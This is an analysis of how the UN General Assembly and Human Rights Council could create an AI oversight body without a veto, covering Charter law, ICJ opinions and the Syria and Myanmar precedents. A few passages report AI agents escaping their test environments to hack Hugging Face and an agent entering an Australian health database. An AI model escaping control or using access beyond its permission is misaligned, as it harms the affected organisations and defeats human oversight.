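# Building AI oversight through the UN General Assembly and Human Rights Council, where no veto applies

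## The veto, and what the General Assembly and Human Rights Council can do without it

Three organs of the United Nations (UN) could plausibly create a body to oversee artificial intelligence (AI). The Security Council, which deals with peace and security, is the only one that can order states to act, but any of its five permanent members can veto such an order. The General Assembly seats all 193 member states. The Human Rights Council, which the Assembly set up in 2006, is a smaller elected organ in Geneva. Both decide by vote with no veto, but most of what they adopt is advice. They have still founded bodies that investigate atrocities and, in 2025, one that assesses the science of AI, so a body for AI oversight could start there too.

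Interest in such a body has grown quickly. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. In a speech to the Security Council on 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to work toward a shared framework for managing AI risk, backed by independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Council is the UN organ least able to agree on such a framework.

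### How the veto works, and who might use it

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, a procedural decision needs nine votes from any of the fifteen. Every other decision needs nine votes with no permanent member voting against, so one permanent member can veto a text that the other fourteen support. A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, and the United Nations' *Voting System* explains that the text still passes if it gets nine votes. It can pass even if all five permanent members abstain.

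The veto matters because it can block Security Council decisions, which all UN members agree to carry out under Article 25 of the Charter. Under Chapter VII, the Council can determine that a threat to the peace exists, have states cut economic relations or communications with an offender and, if that is not enough, use force. An AI oversight body backed by Chapter VII could demand entry to a data centre, and a refusal could lead to sanctions. A body created elsewhere in the UN would not start with that backing.

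The Security Council may also create subsidiary organs to help it do its own work. Article 29, which allows this, falls under the heading "Procedure", so a lawyer could argue that any nine votes are enough to set up a committee on AI. That argument probably would not cover a committee with the power to investigate or bind states, since such a power is hard to present as procedural. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* judges that a dedicated AI body would need a degree of consensus that the permanent members currently lack.

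The two countries that dominate AI development, the United States and China, both hold a veto, and Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) described them as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later he returned to warn that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wants the UN to be the main channel for governing technology but also insists on respect for sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*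 (2026). It is therefore unclear how China would vote on a body with a right to inspect Chinese developers.

The remaining three permanent members are also split. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that at the September 2026 meeting, France urged states to build a global governance mechanism within the UN, and the United Kingdom asked for safe systems and transparent companies. Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls, and wanted any international dialogue to be between governments and run by consensus.

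In July 2026, a group of autonomous AI agents built by OpenAI, an American company, broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. A Security Council inquiry into the incident would have needed the United States to vote in favor or abstain. The Charter makes an exception for Council decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, which includes investigations under Article 34. In those votes, a state that is party to the dispute must abstain. But the exception applies only to parties to the dispute, and it does not cover decisions under Chapter VII.

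A friendly permanent member can also shield a state without a veto, and Syria is the standard example. The Security Council repeatedly failed to refer the situation there to the International Criminal Court, and the General Assembly created the Syria mechanism in response, as the United Nations University's *International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (2016)* (2024) recounts. A country that hosts an AI developer or its data centres could seek the same protection.

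The Security Council can still discuss AI. The United Kingdom called the Council's first formal meeting on the subject in July 2023 and the United States called the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The second meeting took place under a different US president, only nine months before Kratsios's first speech, which shows that positions can change. But when Slovenia organised a joint statement on AI and security at the end of 2025, only France, Denmark and Greece joined it, so four of the five permanent members stayed out, as the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes.

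### The General Assembly: one state, one vote

Each of the General Assembly's 193 members has one vote, whatever its size or share of the world's computing power. Under Article 18 of the Charter, "important questions", including budgetary matters and recommendations on peace and security, need two-thirds of the members present and voting. Other questions need a simple majority. States negotiate the text of most resolutions beforehand and adopt them by consensus without a vote, as the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly* explains.

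The Assembly counts only members "present and voting", which excludes those that abstain, so a resolution can pass with the support of far fewer than two-thirds of the membership. The resolution that created the Syria mechanism drew 105 votes in favour and 15 against, with 52 abstentions. The votes in favour were 87.5 per cent of those cast, but would have been only 61 per cent if abstentions had counted. Sponsors of an AI body would need 129 votes for a two-thirds majority if every member voted yes or no, but could need far fewer if doubtful states abstained.

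The majority required also depends on how the sponsors describe the body. If they present it as a matter of international security or ask for money, the resolution needs a two-thirds majority. A resolution on scientific cooperation could pass by simple majority.

The Assembly's resolutions are usually recommendations, which a state may ignore without breaking the law. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* lists only a few binding decisions, chiefly those on the UN's regular budget, elections to other UN organs and the admission of new members. Article 17 obliges all members to pay the shares of the regular budget that the Assembly sets, and Article 22 lets the Assembly create whatever subsidiary organs it thinks it needs. These powers let a majority found an AI body and charge part of its cost to the states that voted against it, but not order a company, or the government that licenses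 it, to open its files. Russia and Syria contested even the power to found such bodies when the Assembly set up the Syria mechanism.

The General Assembly can only recommend action, even under "Uniting for peace", a 1950 resolution that lets it take up a threat to the peace when a veto has stopped the Security Council from acting. The Assembly can then propose collective measures, but each member state chooses whether to take part.

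### The Human Rights Council: 47 seats and a narrower subject

The Human Rights Council is a subsidiary organ of the General Assembly. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Human Rights Council* (2006), set its membership at 47 states, which the Assembly elects by secret ballot for three-year terms. No state has a permanent seat, and none may serve more than two consecutive terms. African and Asian states have thirteen seats each, Latin American and Caribbean states eight, Western European and other states seven, and Eastern European states six. The African and Asian groups could pass a resolution against the votes of all other members if they voted together.

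The Human Rights Council follows the rules of the Assembly's committees, which decide by a simple majority of those present and voting, with no two-thirds requirement for sensitive subjects. Most of its decisions also come without a vote. At the session of June and July 2026, members adopted 28 texts, 25 of them by consensus, according to the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council*. A member with the support of a third of the membership can call a special session, which after a serious AI incident might be quicker than waiting for the Assembly's autumn calendar.

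The Human Rights Council's main constraint is its subject matter. It addresses violations of human rights and makes recommendations about them, so its members would have to treat an AI incident as a human rights matter before they could act. They could easily do so for the incident Australia's prime minister disclosed in September 2026, in which an OpenAI agent got into a government database of health statistics, because it raises an obvious privacy issue. It would be much harder if a laboratory lost control of a model for an afternoon and harmed nobody, though people who worry about loss of control would want to know about it. The Council also cannot approve its own budget, because only the General Assembly has that power.

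### The bodies these two organs create

Commissions of inquiry are the best-known kind. They gather information about alleged violations of human rights law or the laws of war and publish their findings. The International Peace Institute (2017), a think tank in New York, groups fact-finding missions with them. It traces the legal basis for the Human Rights Council's commissions to the Council's founding resolution, which directs it to address violations and respond promptly to emergencies. The fact-finding mission for Sudan, created in 2023, is a current example. It ends unless it is renewed. The UN Human Rights Council (2026) extended it for one year and heard an update from it in June 2026.

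Evidence-collecting mechanisms preserve evidence of serious crimes for use in court and build confidential case files for prosecutors. The Assembly created the first, for Syria, in 2016, and the Human Rights Council created one for Myanmar in 2018. Neither mechanism can charge or try anyone.

Special procedures are unpaid independent experts the Human Rights Council appoints to monitor a country or a theme. They visit countries, report publicly, and write to governments and companies. For instance, the special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territory reports every year and relies on the UN's human rights office for logistical help, according to the UN's *UN Human Rights Council and the Question of Palestine*.

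Scientific panels review research but do not conduct investigations. The one for AI is the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Panel), whose 40 experts serve under a 2025 Assembly resolution. They write an annual report for the Global Dialogue, a yearly UN meeting on AI governance, and can also write shorter briefs on subjects they choose. Their remit excludes military uses of AI. According to the United Nations, the AI Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", and the Global Dialogue is not a regulator either.

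### Five oversight functions

Overseeing AI involves five separate tasks. Assessing the science means working out what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. Receiving reports means giving companies, governments and employees a way to report accidents and near misses. Investigating incidents means establishing what happened and who was responsible. Verifying compliance means checking, before anything has gone wrong, whether a developer or a state is keeping its commitments. Imposing consequences means penalising a breach through sanctions, fines or the loss of a licence.

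Experts and executives who addressed the Security Council in September 2026 called for several of these, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the AI Panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed ways for states to evaluate advanced models and verify each other's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested compulsory sharing of the full record of an AI agent's actions.

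The table sets the five tasks against what the four kinds of body have done so far, mostly in fields other than AI.

| Kind of body | Assessing the science | Receiving reports | Investigating incidents | Verifying compliance | Imposing consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissions of inquiry | No | Yes, as material for their own inquiries | Yes, alleged rights violations | Only after the event | No |
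| Evidence-collecting mechanisms | No | Yes, as evidence | Yes, alleged international crimes | No | No, but courts can use their files |
| Special procedures | Partly, in reports on a theme | Yes, including individual complaints | Partly, through visits and letters | Partly, by judging a state's record | No |
| Scientific panels | Yes | No | No, though the AI Panel has described one AI incident | No | No |

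The last entry in the investigation column needs a caveat, because the AI Panel's job is to synthesise and analyse existing research, and it has no investigators of its own. In September 2026 it published a brief describing how the OpenAI agents escaped and coordinated their attack on Hugging Face. The brief is useful, and was quick by UN standards, but an account of this kind depends heavily on what the companies involved have chosen to disclose.

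Verification is weak across these bodies. The closest equivalent in the human rights system is the universal periodic review, in which the Human Rights Council examines every state's record in turn. The Council's founding resolution describes the review as cooperative, with the full involvement of the country under review, so it falls well short of an inspection. The International Peace Institute (2017) reviewed each of the Syria mechanism's powers and found no enforcement measures. A national court that receives one of the mechanism's files can convict and punish someone, but the mechanism itself cannot.

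A proposal for an AI body therefore has to pass three tests, authority, funding and access, at every step from the founding text to the use of the findings. Authority depends on whether the founding organ can lawfully grant a power and whether anyone has to obey when the body uses it. Funding from the regular budget spreads the cost over all members, while voluntary contributions leave the body dependent on the states and private donors who choose to give. Access is likely to be the hardest test for AI, because a small number of companies control the models and logs and employ the engineers who understand them, and the leading companies are in two countries that are free to ignore an Assembly recommendation.

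## Deciding which powers the Assembly can lawfully give a new body

The UN has no court that can strike down a General Assembly resolution. A government that believes the Assembly has given a new body unlawful powers can protest, refuse to cooperate and urge others to do the same. It can also try to persuade a majority to ask the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, for an advisory opinion. These opinions do not bind states, but UN lawyers and most governments treat them as the best guide to what the Charter means. Opinions from 1954, 1962 and 2004 answer most of the legal questions that the sponsors of an AI body would face. Russia and Syria raised those questions most sharply in 2017, when they challenged the legality of the Syria mechanism.

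### What the Charter's text allows

Article 10 lets the Assembly discuss anything within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations about it to states or to the Security Council. Article 13 requires it to initiate studies on international cooperation and human rights, which is the most natural basis for a scientific panel. Article 14 lets it recommend measures for the peaceful adjustment of any situation, "regardless of origin", that it thinks likely to harm the general welfare or friendly relations among nations. An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory could create such a situation. Article 22 lets the Assembly set up the subsidiary organs it "deems necessary for the performance of its functions". Much of the argument over Syria was about the phrase "performance of its functions", because it suggests that a new organ has to serve some function the Assembly already has.

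Three other provisions restrict the Assembly. Article 11(2) requires it to refer to the Security Council any question of peace and security on which "action" is necessary. Article 12 bars it from making recommendations on a dispute or situation while the Security Council is exercising its functions on that matter. Article 2(7) bars the whole UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII. A government that wanted to keep inspectors away from its AI companies would probably cite Article 2(7) first, since licensing and policing companies is ordinarily a domestic matter.

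### Russia's and Syria's case against the Syria mechanism

Seven weeks after the Assembly created the mechanism, Russia's UN mission objected in its *Note verbale dated 8 February 2017*. The note argued that analysing evidence and preparing case files is a prosecutor's work, that prosecution and criminal investigation are not among the Assembly's functions, and that the Assembly "cannot create an organ that has more powers than the Assembly itself". According to the note, only the Security Council had ever created bodies to assist criminal investigations. Where the Assembly had taken part in such work, it had asked the Secretary-General to negotiate with a state that had already agreed. Syria had not agreed and had voted against the resolution, so the note argued that creating the mechanism without a Chapter VII decision violated Syria's sovereignty.

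If Russia was right, the mechanism did not legally exist. It could not have a head, staff or immunity, or make agreements with states, and no court could use what it collected. In its note, Russia also objected to the terms of reference that the UN Secretariat had written after the vote. These described a "quasi-prosecutorial function" and required the mechanism to look for evidence linking individuals to crimes. Russia considered that this went beyond what the Assembly had approved.

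Syria followed twelve days later with the *Letter dated 20 February 2017* from the Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the United Nations. It repeated most of Russia's points and put more weight on Article 12, arguing that the Assembly had to stay out because the Security Council was still dealing with Syria. It also objected that the mechanism would usurp the powers of Syria's public prosecutor and save evidence for courts that did not yet exist. Both governments refused to cooperate and asked other states to do the same.

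An opponent of an AI body could reuse nearly all of these objections, replacing the public prosecutor with a national AI regulator, so their merits are worth examining in some detail.

### Can an organ have powers that its creator lacks?

In *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), the International Court of Justice rejected an argument very similar to Russia's later claim that the Assembly cannot create an organ more powerful than itself. The Assembly had set up a tribunal in 1949 to hear employment disputes between the UN and its staff. In 1953 the Secretary-General asked for $179,420 to pay the tribunal's awards in eleven cases. Some governments argued that the Assembly could refuse, partly because a subordinate body could not bind its creator.

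The judges rejected this view by nine votes to three. They accepted that the Charter gives the Assembly no judicial functions, but held that it could still create a true court whose judgments bound the Assembly itself. In creating one, the Assembly was using its power under Article 101 to make rules for UN staff, and "was not delegating the performance of its own functions".

That reasoning also limits the precedent. The judges would find an implied Charter power to create the tribunal only if that power was essential to the UN's duties. They thought it was, because the UN is immune from suit in national courts and its employees would otherwise have had no judicial remedy. An organ the Assembly creates can therefore do things that the Assembly cannot do itself, but only on subjects that the Charter assigns to the Assembly.

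Scholars disagree about how far the Assembly's power to create judicial bodies extends. Christian Wenaweser, Liechtenstein's ambassador to the UN, and James Cockayne argued in the United Nations University's *Justice for Syria?* that the Assembly is free to create one, since it has already done so with the Court's approval. Just Security's *Does the U.N. General Assembly have the authority*, written before the Syria mechanism existed, interpreted the same opinion more narrowly, arguing that Article 22 only lets the Assembly choose an organisational form for powers it already holds. The Security Council based its criminal tribunals on Article 41, which covers binding measures short of force, and the Assembly has no equivalent.

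Ramsden (2021), in *The role of the United Nations General Assembly in advancing accountability*, takes a position between the two. The 1954 opinion would support an Assembly tribunal if its sponsors could link it to a function in the Charter's text, perhaps the promotion of human rights under Article 55. But Ramsden notes that the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal thought the Assembly could not have created a tribunal like theirs. The Australian scholar Rebecca Barber has argued that the Assembly's peacekeeping forces, inquiries and help for a Cambodian war crimes court show that it could also create a tribunal. Ramsden replies that none of these bodies had coercive powers of its own, so a tribunal modelled on them would still need the consent of the state concerned.

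The narrower reading is the safer one for AI. Article 101 of the Charter puts UN staff under the Assembly's rules, but no article does the same for AI developers or private companies of any kind. The one plausible exception is a small one, covering the AI systems that the UN's own employees use. The Assembly could probably give an AI body binding authority over those systems, because it already regulates how UN employees work.

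### Prosecuting and preparing to prosecute

Russia's second complaint, that prosecution is not the Assembly's business, fails because the Syria mechanism does not prosecute. In Just Security's *Russia Maintains Objection to General Assembly’s Mechanism for Syria*, the lawyer Alex Whiting described it as a fact-gathering body that depends entirely on voluntary cooperation. It is "quasi-prosecutorial" only in that its evidence must be good enough for a criminal court. The Assembly may need such evidence to decide what to recommend, for example whether to urge the Security Council to refer a situation to the International Criminal Court. Articles 10 and 22 together therefore allow the Assembly to create a body to gather it.

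Ramsden also distinguishes preparing a case from coercing anyone, and cites the Assembly's past practice in support. The Assembly has created inquiries since the 1940s, including on Greece, Hungary, the Congo and Mozambique. In 1986 it called for case files on the people most responsible for apartheid in South Africa, which other states could use to prosecute them.

These precedents are somewhat weaker than the replies to Russia suggest. The governments of Cambodia and Guatemala both consented to the Assembly's support for prosecutions there. Russia therefore had some grounds for calling the Syria mechanism new, although that alone does not make it unlawful. Ramsden also concedes that the vote on the mechanism was too divided to count, by itself, as general agreement about what the Charter means. A resolution creating an AI body would therefore carry more legal as well as political weight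 if it were adopted by consensus.

Whiting also conceded that a body with binding authority to investigate would be beyond the Assembly's competence, which matters more for AI than it did for Syria. His defence of the Syria mechanism works only because the mechanism cannot compel anyone.

### When the state concerned has not consented

The strongest objection is about consent, and the answer comes from the International Court of Justice's *Certain Expenses of U.N* (1962). Some members had objected to sharing the costs of UN forces in the Middle East and the Congo, arguing that only the Security Council could act to maintain peace. The judges found that the Security Council's responsibility for maintaining peace is "primary" but not exclusive. They read "action" in Article 11(2) to mean coercive or enforcement action, which only the Security Council may take, and so the Assembly may take other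 measures to maintain peace.

Under the opinion, the Assembly can create subsidiary organs for "investigation, observation and supervision", but the way they operate "depends on the consent of the State or States concerned". This passage comes close to a legal charter for an AI oversight body, since it allows the Assembly to create a body to supervise something. It also contains the main limit on such a body, which is that a state can refuse to let it work on its territory.

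The reading had critics from the start. The Soviet judge Vladimir Koretsky accused the majority of trying to soften the military purpose of the force in the Middle East (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koretsky*). According to Ramsden, even creating a simple inquiry against a state's wishes was contentious in the early 1960s, but the Assembly's power to do so is not seriously disputed today. Syria could therefore decide who entered its territory, but it could not veto the mechanism's creation.

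The same distinction answers most objections under Article 2(7). Wenaweser and Cockayne argued that the mechanism does not interfere in Syria's affairs, because it helps anyone with valid jurisdiction over the crimes, Syria first of all. An AI body that collects evidence from outside a country would have a similar defence. It would also have a better defence when an incident crosses borders. If an American company's agent gets into an Australian government database, it is hard to call the matter essentially domestic to the United States. Involvement in a case confined to one laboratory would be harder to defend.

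Some lawyers have argued that Article 2(5), which obliges members to give the UN "every assistance in any action it takes", creates a duty to cooperate. The American scholar Blaine Sloan argued that creating a subsidiary organ is such an action, and in 2000 a UN panel on peace operations expected states to assist the Secretary-General's fact-finders under the same article. Ramsden reports that most commentators limit the duty to action by the Security Council, and inquiries have generally assumed that cooperation is voluntary. Ramsden thinks UN members could one day adopt a wider reading but finds too little support for it now.

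A narrower duty to cooperate with investigations may be developing outside the Charter. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has written that states should cooperate in good faith with international mechanisms investigating violations of the right to life. Its comments are persuasive rather than binding. Investigators could cite this one to a state party after an AI incident that killed people, but not after a near miss.

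### When the Security Council is already dealing with the matter

Syria's argument from Article 12 would have been strong in 1949. That year the Assembly declined to recommend measures on Indonesia, partly because the question was still before the Security Council. In the early years the Security Council sometimes removed items from its agenda so that the Assembly could take them up. By the 1960s the Assembly no longer waited for this, and it adopted recommendations on the Congo and on Portugal's colonies while both were still on the Security Council's agenda. The UN's chief lawyer explained that Article 12 applied only while the Security Council was exercising its functions "at this moment".

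The International Court of Justice approved this practice in its 2004 opinion on the wall Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory. Israel had argued that the Assembly could not ask for the opinion because the Security Council was actively engaged in the Middle East. The judges replied that a request for an opinion is not a recommendation, but they examined Article 12 anyway. They noted that the Assembly and the Council increasingly worked on the same situations in parallel, with the Assembly also considering humanitarian, social and economic aspects, and held that this was consistent with the Charter.

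Security Council debates on AI would therefore not stop the Assembly from creating an AI body, and a permanent member could not stop the Assembly from acting on an incident merely by leaving it on the Security Council's agenda. The legal risk would be greater if the Security Council were negotiating or enforcing measures on that incident. Even then, a standing body with a general mandate would be easier to defend than a recommendation about the incident.

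Practice since 2017 has favoured the mechanism. Russia repeated its objections in the Assembly in 2019, but by the end of 2023 the mechanism had received requests for help from 16 jurisdictions, according to the United Nations University's *International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism* (2024). The Assad government had refused to recognise the mechanism. After that government fell in December 2024, Syria's new foreign minister attended an Assembly debate on the mechanism, according to the UN General Assembly's record of the meeting. The IIIM's *Strengthening cooperation across borders is critical to advancing accountability* described continuing engagement with the Syrian authorities in 2026. These events do not amount to a court ruling that Russia was wrong, but they suggest that an AI body founded over a major power's objections might outlast them too.

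### What Uniting for Peace adds

Sponsors whose proposals are vetoed often invoke the 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution, which the United States proposed during the Korean War, when Soviet vetoes were blocking further decisions. The resolution applies only if there has been a veto and there appears to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. For a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, the Assembly can recommend measures that include armed force. If the Assembly is not in session, nine members of the Security Council or a majority of all UN members can have it meet within 24 hours.

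In *Uniting for Peace* (2014), Johnson, a former deputy head of the UN's legal office, concluded that the Uniting for Peace procedure is mostly unnecessary today. The Assembly now sits almost all year and no longer treats the Security Council's agenda as a bar to acting. It can also recommend sanctions without invoking the resolution, as it did in 1986 when it asked states to tighten an oil embargo on South Africa. The Assembly later created the Syria mechanism at an ordinary session. Scharf, in *Power Shift*, sees that mechanism and the revival of Uniting for Peace over Ukraine in 2022 as a shift of power toward the Assembly. The shift is real but political, since neither event gave the Assembly new power to bind states.

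The emergency-session procedure could still help after a serious AI incident by giving the matter urgency. It depends on a veto, so it would be unavailable if a draft resolution failed to win nine votes in the Security Council or if its sponsors withdrew it to avoid a veto. Once an emergency session had opened, the Assembly would be fairly free to decide what to do. In the 2004 opinion, the judges found it irrelevant that nobody had first asked the Security Council to request the opinion. The Assembly could similarly use the veto of a text condemning an AI attack to open a session and found an investigative body, even if the text had never mentioned one.

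### The Human Rights Council as an organ of an organ

The Assembly created the Human Rights Council, which the Charter does not mention. Any body the Council creates must fit within both the Council's mandate and the Assembly's powers, so an opponent can challenge it on either ground. Barber (2021), in *The Powers of the UN General Assembly*, observes that the Council can sometimes move faster or more boldly than the Assembly, but that the Assembly's resolutions carry more weight.

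The Myanmar mechanism shows how sponsors can repair this weakness. The Human Rights Council created it in September 2018, and Ramsden notes that the Assembly welcomed it in the preamble of a resolution before the end of that year. A preamble confers no powers, but the welcome meant that the wider UN membership, and not only the Council's 47 states, had approved the mechanism. In December 2019, Myanmar complained in the Assembly that the Council had set a "grave negative precedent" by involving political organs in the work of prosecutors. By then the Assembly had endorsed the mechanism when it could have disowned it, which made it much harder to argue that the Council had gone further than its parent body wanted.

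A similar sequence could work for an AI body concerned with privacy, discrimination or deaths. The Human Rights Council could found it quickly and ask the Assembly to welcome it at the Assembly's next session. That welcome would not widen the range of subjects the Council can address, however, so the Assembly would have to pass its own resolution to found a body to monitor loss of control or the security of AI models.

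### The five oversight functions

Under the three opinions, the Assembly can grant some AI oversight powers on its own, while others work only if the state concerned agrees, and others need a treaty or a Chapter VII decision. Each of the five oversight functions includes more than one of these kinds of power, so a mandate that says only "investigate" or "verify" doesn't specify which kinds it covers.

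| Oversight function | The Assembly can grant alone | The state concerned must consent | Needs a treaty or Chapter VII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the science | Studies based on published or volunteered material | Tests at government facilities | A duty on developers to hand over unreleased models |
| Receiving reports | A channel open to anyone willing to report | Access to the files of a national regulator | A duty on companies in every member state to report |
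| Investigating incidents | Remote inquiry and published findings | Site visits and interviews on the state's territory | Power to compel documents and testimony |
| Verifying compliance | Comparing public conduct with public commitments | Inspection by invitation | Inspection as of right |
| Imposing consequences | Criticism and recommended sanctions | Penalties under the state's own law | Binding international sanctions or fines |

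The Assembly has already used its power over the first function by creating the AI Panel. It could add a reporting channel with little legal difficulty, since nothing in the Charter prevents a UN office from accepting information. But an engineer who sent an incident log to the UN might break an employment contract or a secrecy law, and an Assembly resolution would not be a defence in a national court. Protection for whistleblowers has to come from national law or a treaty.

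The Australian database incident shows what an investigation could achieve at the lower levels. Without US consent, Australia could invite UN investigators in, let them interview officials and give them its own record of what the agent did. The investigators could request OpenAI's internal logs and the instructions its staff gave the agent, but could not compel OpenAI to hand them over. They might therefore establish what happened to the database but not why.

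The Assembly is weakest at imposing consequences. It could follow its South African precedent and recommend that states stop supplying advanced chips to a developer that had concealed a dangerous incident. The United States and Taiwan, whose companies design and make most of those chips, would decide for themselves whether to comply, and Taiwan is not a UN member. The Assembly also cannot suspend or expel a member state on its own, because Articles 5 and 6 of the UN Charter require a recommendation from the Security Council, where the veto applies.

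### Could the Assembly ever order the inspection of a data centre?

Under current law, the Assembly almost certainly cannot give a new body the power to order states to admit inspectors. A binding order of this kind is coercive, and the 1962 opinion reserves coercion for the Security Council. The 1954 opinion does not support the power either, because the judges relied on staff rules, and there are no comparable rules for inspecting private data centres. Calling the visit "supervision" does not change this, since supervision requires consent under the 1962 opinion.

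Lawyers could come to read the Charter differently if nearly all UN members, including the states that host the largest data centres, accepted that Article 2(5) obliges them to admit Assembly inspectors. This is possible in theory, but the United States and China would have to accept a duty that they could more easily write into a treaty, with limits of their own choosing. A majority that outvoted them would have a much weaker claim to have changed the law.

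Ramsden discusses another theory, which lawyers have proposed for prosecuting crimes against humanity in North Korea. Any state may prosecute certain international crimes wherever they occur, so states might pool that right and give it to a body created by the Assembly. This theory does not transfer well to AI, because training a dangerous model is not an international crime and states have no comparable right to inspect computers in each other's territory.

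Consent is a better prospect than any of these arguments, and it need not always come from the United States or China. Permission from the state where the data centre stands matters most. American companies run data centres abroad, and a host country could make inspection by a UN body a condition of the operating licence. That country's law would then require the company to accept the inspection, and the UN body would be there with the country's consent. A company could also invite inspectors into a data centre in the United States, although the government could refuse them visas or forbid the company to share controlled technology.

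Governments can withdraw this kind of permission. The UN force that the Assembly sent to the Middle East in 1956 left in 1967 after Egypt withdrew its consent. A host country might do the same under pressure from Washington or the company, and a developer that wanted to avoid inspection could train its most capable models in its home country.

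## Writing a mandate that can win the vote

A body's mandate sets out what it may do, on which subjects, for how long and for whom. The sponsors of an AI body have to decide before drafting one whether they want consensus or are prepared to win a contested vote. The General Assembly adopts a text without a vote only if no member asks for one, so any government can bargain for weaker wording by threatening to call a vote. This threat is much weaker than a veto, because the sponsors can hold the vote and win it. But sponsors who treat consensus as essential give every other member something close to a veto over each clause.

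The Assembly's resolution 71/248 on Syria and the Human Rights Council's resolution 39/2 on Myanmar both went to a vote, and each created a body that collects evidence for criminal trials. Resolution 79/325 on AI, which the Assembly adopted without a vote, created a panel that reviews research. The subject explains part of the difference, since nobody was proposing to prosecute AI developers. But successive drafts show that negotiators also removed stronger wording from the AI text.

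### How the three texts passed

Liechtenstein and Qatar led the group of states that wrote the Syria resolution, and they moved fast. In the UN General Assembly's record of the debate (2016), Egypt's delegate complained that most members had first received the draft on Friday 16 December. The sponsors submitted it on the Monday and the Assembly voted on the Wednesday. By then, according to Egypt, any amendment needed the approval of all 59 sponsoring countries. Before the vote, Liechtenstein's ambassador, Christian Wenaweser, told the Assembly that the sponsors had revised the text after open consultations, though he accepted that some delegations would have liked more conversations. In the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *A memorandum to the Secretary General of the United Nations* (2017), 21 Syrian organisations welcomed the resolution but were disappointed that they had had no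 part in drafting it.

The sponsors won 105 of the 120 votes cast, when even the two-thirds rule would have required only 80. But this margin depended on doubtful states abstaining. If 38 of the 52 abstainers had voted no, the sponsors would have had 105 of 158 votes, just short of two-thirds.

Several states abstained partly over procedure. Egypt objected to the secrecy of the drafting, and Singapore to creating a body before anyone had settled its detailed terms. Indonesia thought the mandate was unclear and feared it would duplicate existing inquiries. Longer consultations might have won some of these states over, but sponsors who only need to win can accept abstentions, and the delay would have given Russia and Syria more time to lobby for votes against.

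The Myanmar resolution passed by 35 votes to 3, with 7 abstentions, as UN Geneva reported at the end of the September 2018 session. China, the Philippines and Burundi voted against. CIVICUS's *Outcomes & Reflections from 39th Session of UN Human Rights Council*, a civil society account of the session, blamed China for blocking consensus. The sponsors had enough votes without consensus because the text was put forward jointly by the European Union and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, whose members often vote on opposite sides when the Council criticises a country. They also had help from the High Commissioner for Human Rights, who had asked members at the previous session to consider a new mechanism, according to the preamble of the UN Human Rights Council's *Situation of human rights of Rohingya Muslims and other minorities in Myanmar*.

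The AI resolution took eight months. UN members had already agreed in September 2024, in a non-binding text called the Global Digital Compact, to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance, so the 2025 talks were about what the panel and dialogue would do. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain ran the talks. In a letter of 4 June, they sent governments a second revised draft with "bridging proposals" for the points still in dispute (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025). On 17 July, they placed a fourth revision under a silence procedure, which meant that the text would count as agreed unless a member objected by 1 p.m. the next day (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025).

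The fourth revision was not final. The UN's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Draft resolution* (2025) came with a fifth, and the Assembly adopted a final version on 26 August. The United States could have forced a vote on it, as it did at the same meeting on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It lost that vote by 114 to 1, according to the UN. It let the AI text through, although it later asked for a recorded vote on the AI Panel's members. The United States was evidently willing to stand alone that day, which suggests that it could accept the AI text. It would probably have reacted differently to a body that could investigate American companies.

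### The three mandates clause by clause

The table compares the main clauses of the three mandates.

| Clause | Syria mechanism (71/248) | Myanmar mechanism (39/2) | AI Panel (79/325) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Violations of humanitarian and human rights law in Syria, by any party | The most serious international crimes and violations of international law in Myanmar | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military AI |
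| Period covered | Since March 2011, with no closing date | Since 2011, with no closing date | None stated |
| Operative verbs | Collect, consolidate, preserve and analyse evidence; prepare files | The same | Synthesise and analyse existing research |
| Who writes the detailed terms | The Secretary-General, within 20 working days | The Secretary-General | The Assembly, in the resolution itself |
| Output | Case files for courts | Case files for courts, and yearly activity reports to the Council and the Assembly | One "non-prescriptive" report a year, and briefs on chosen themes |
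| End date | None | None | None, but the Assembly may decide at its 82nd session whether the terms continue |

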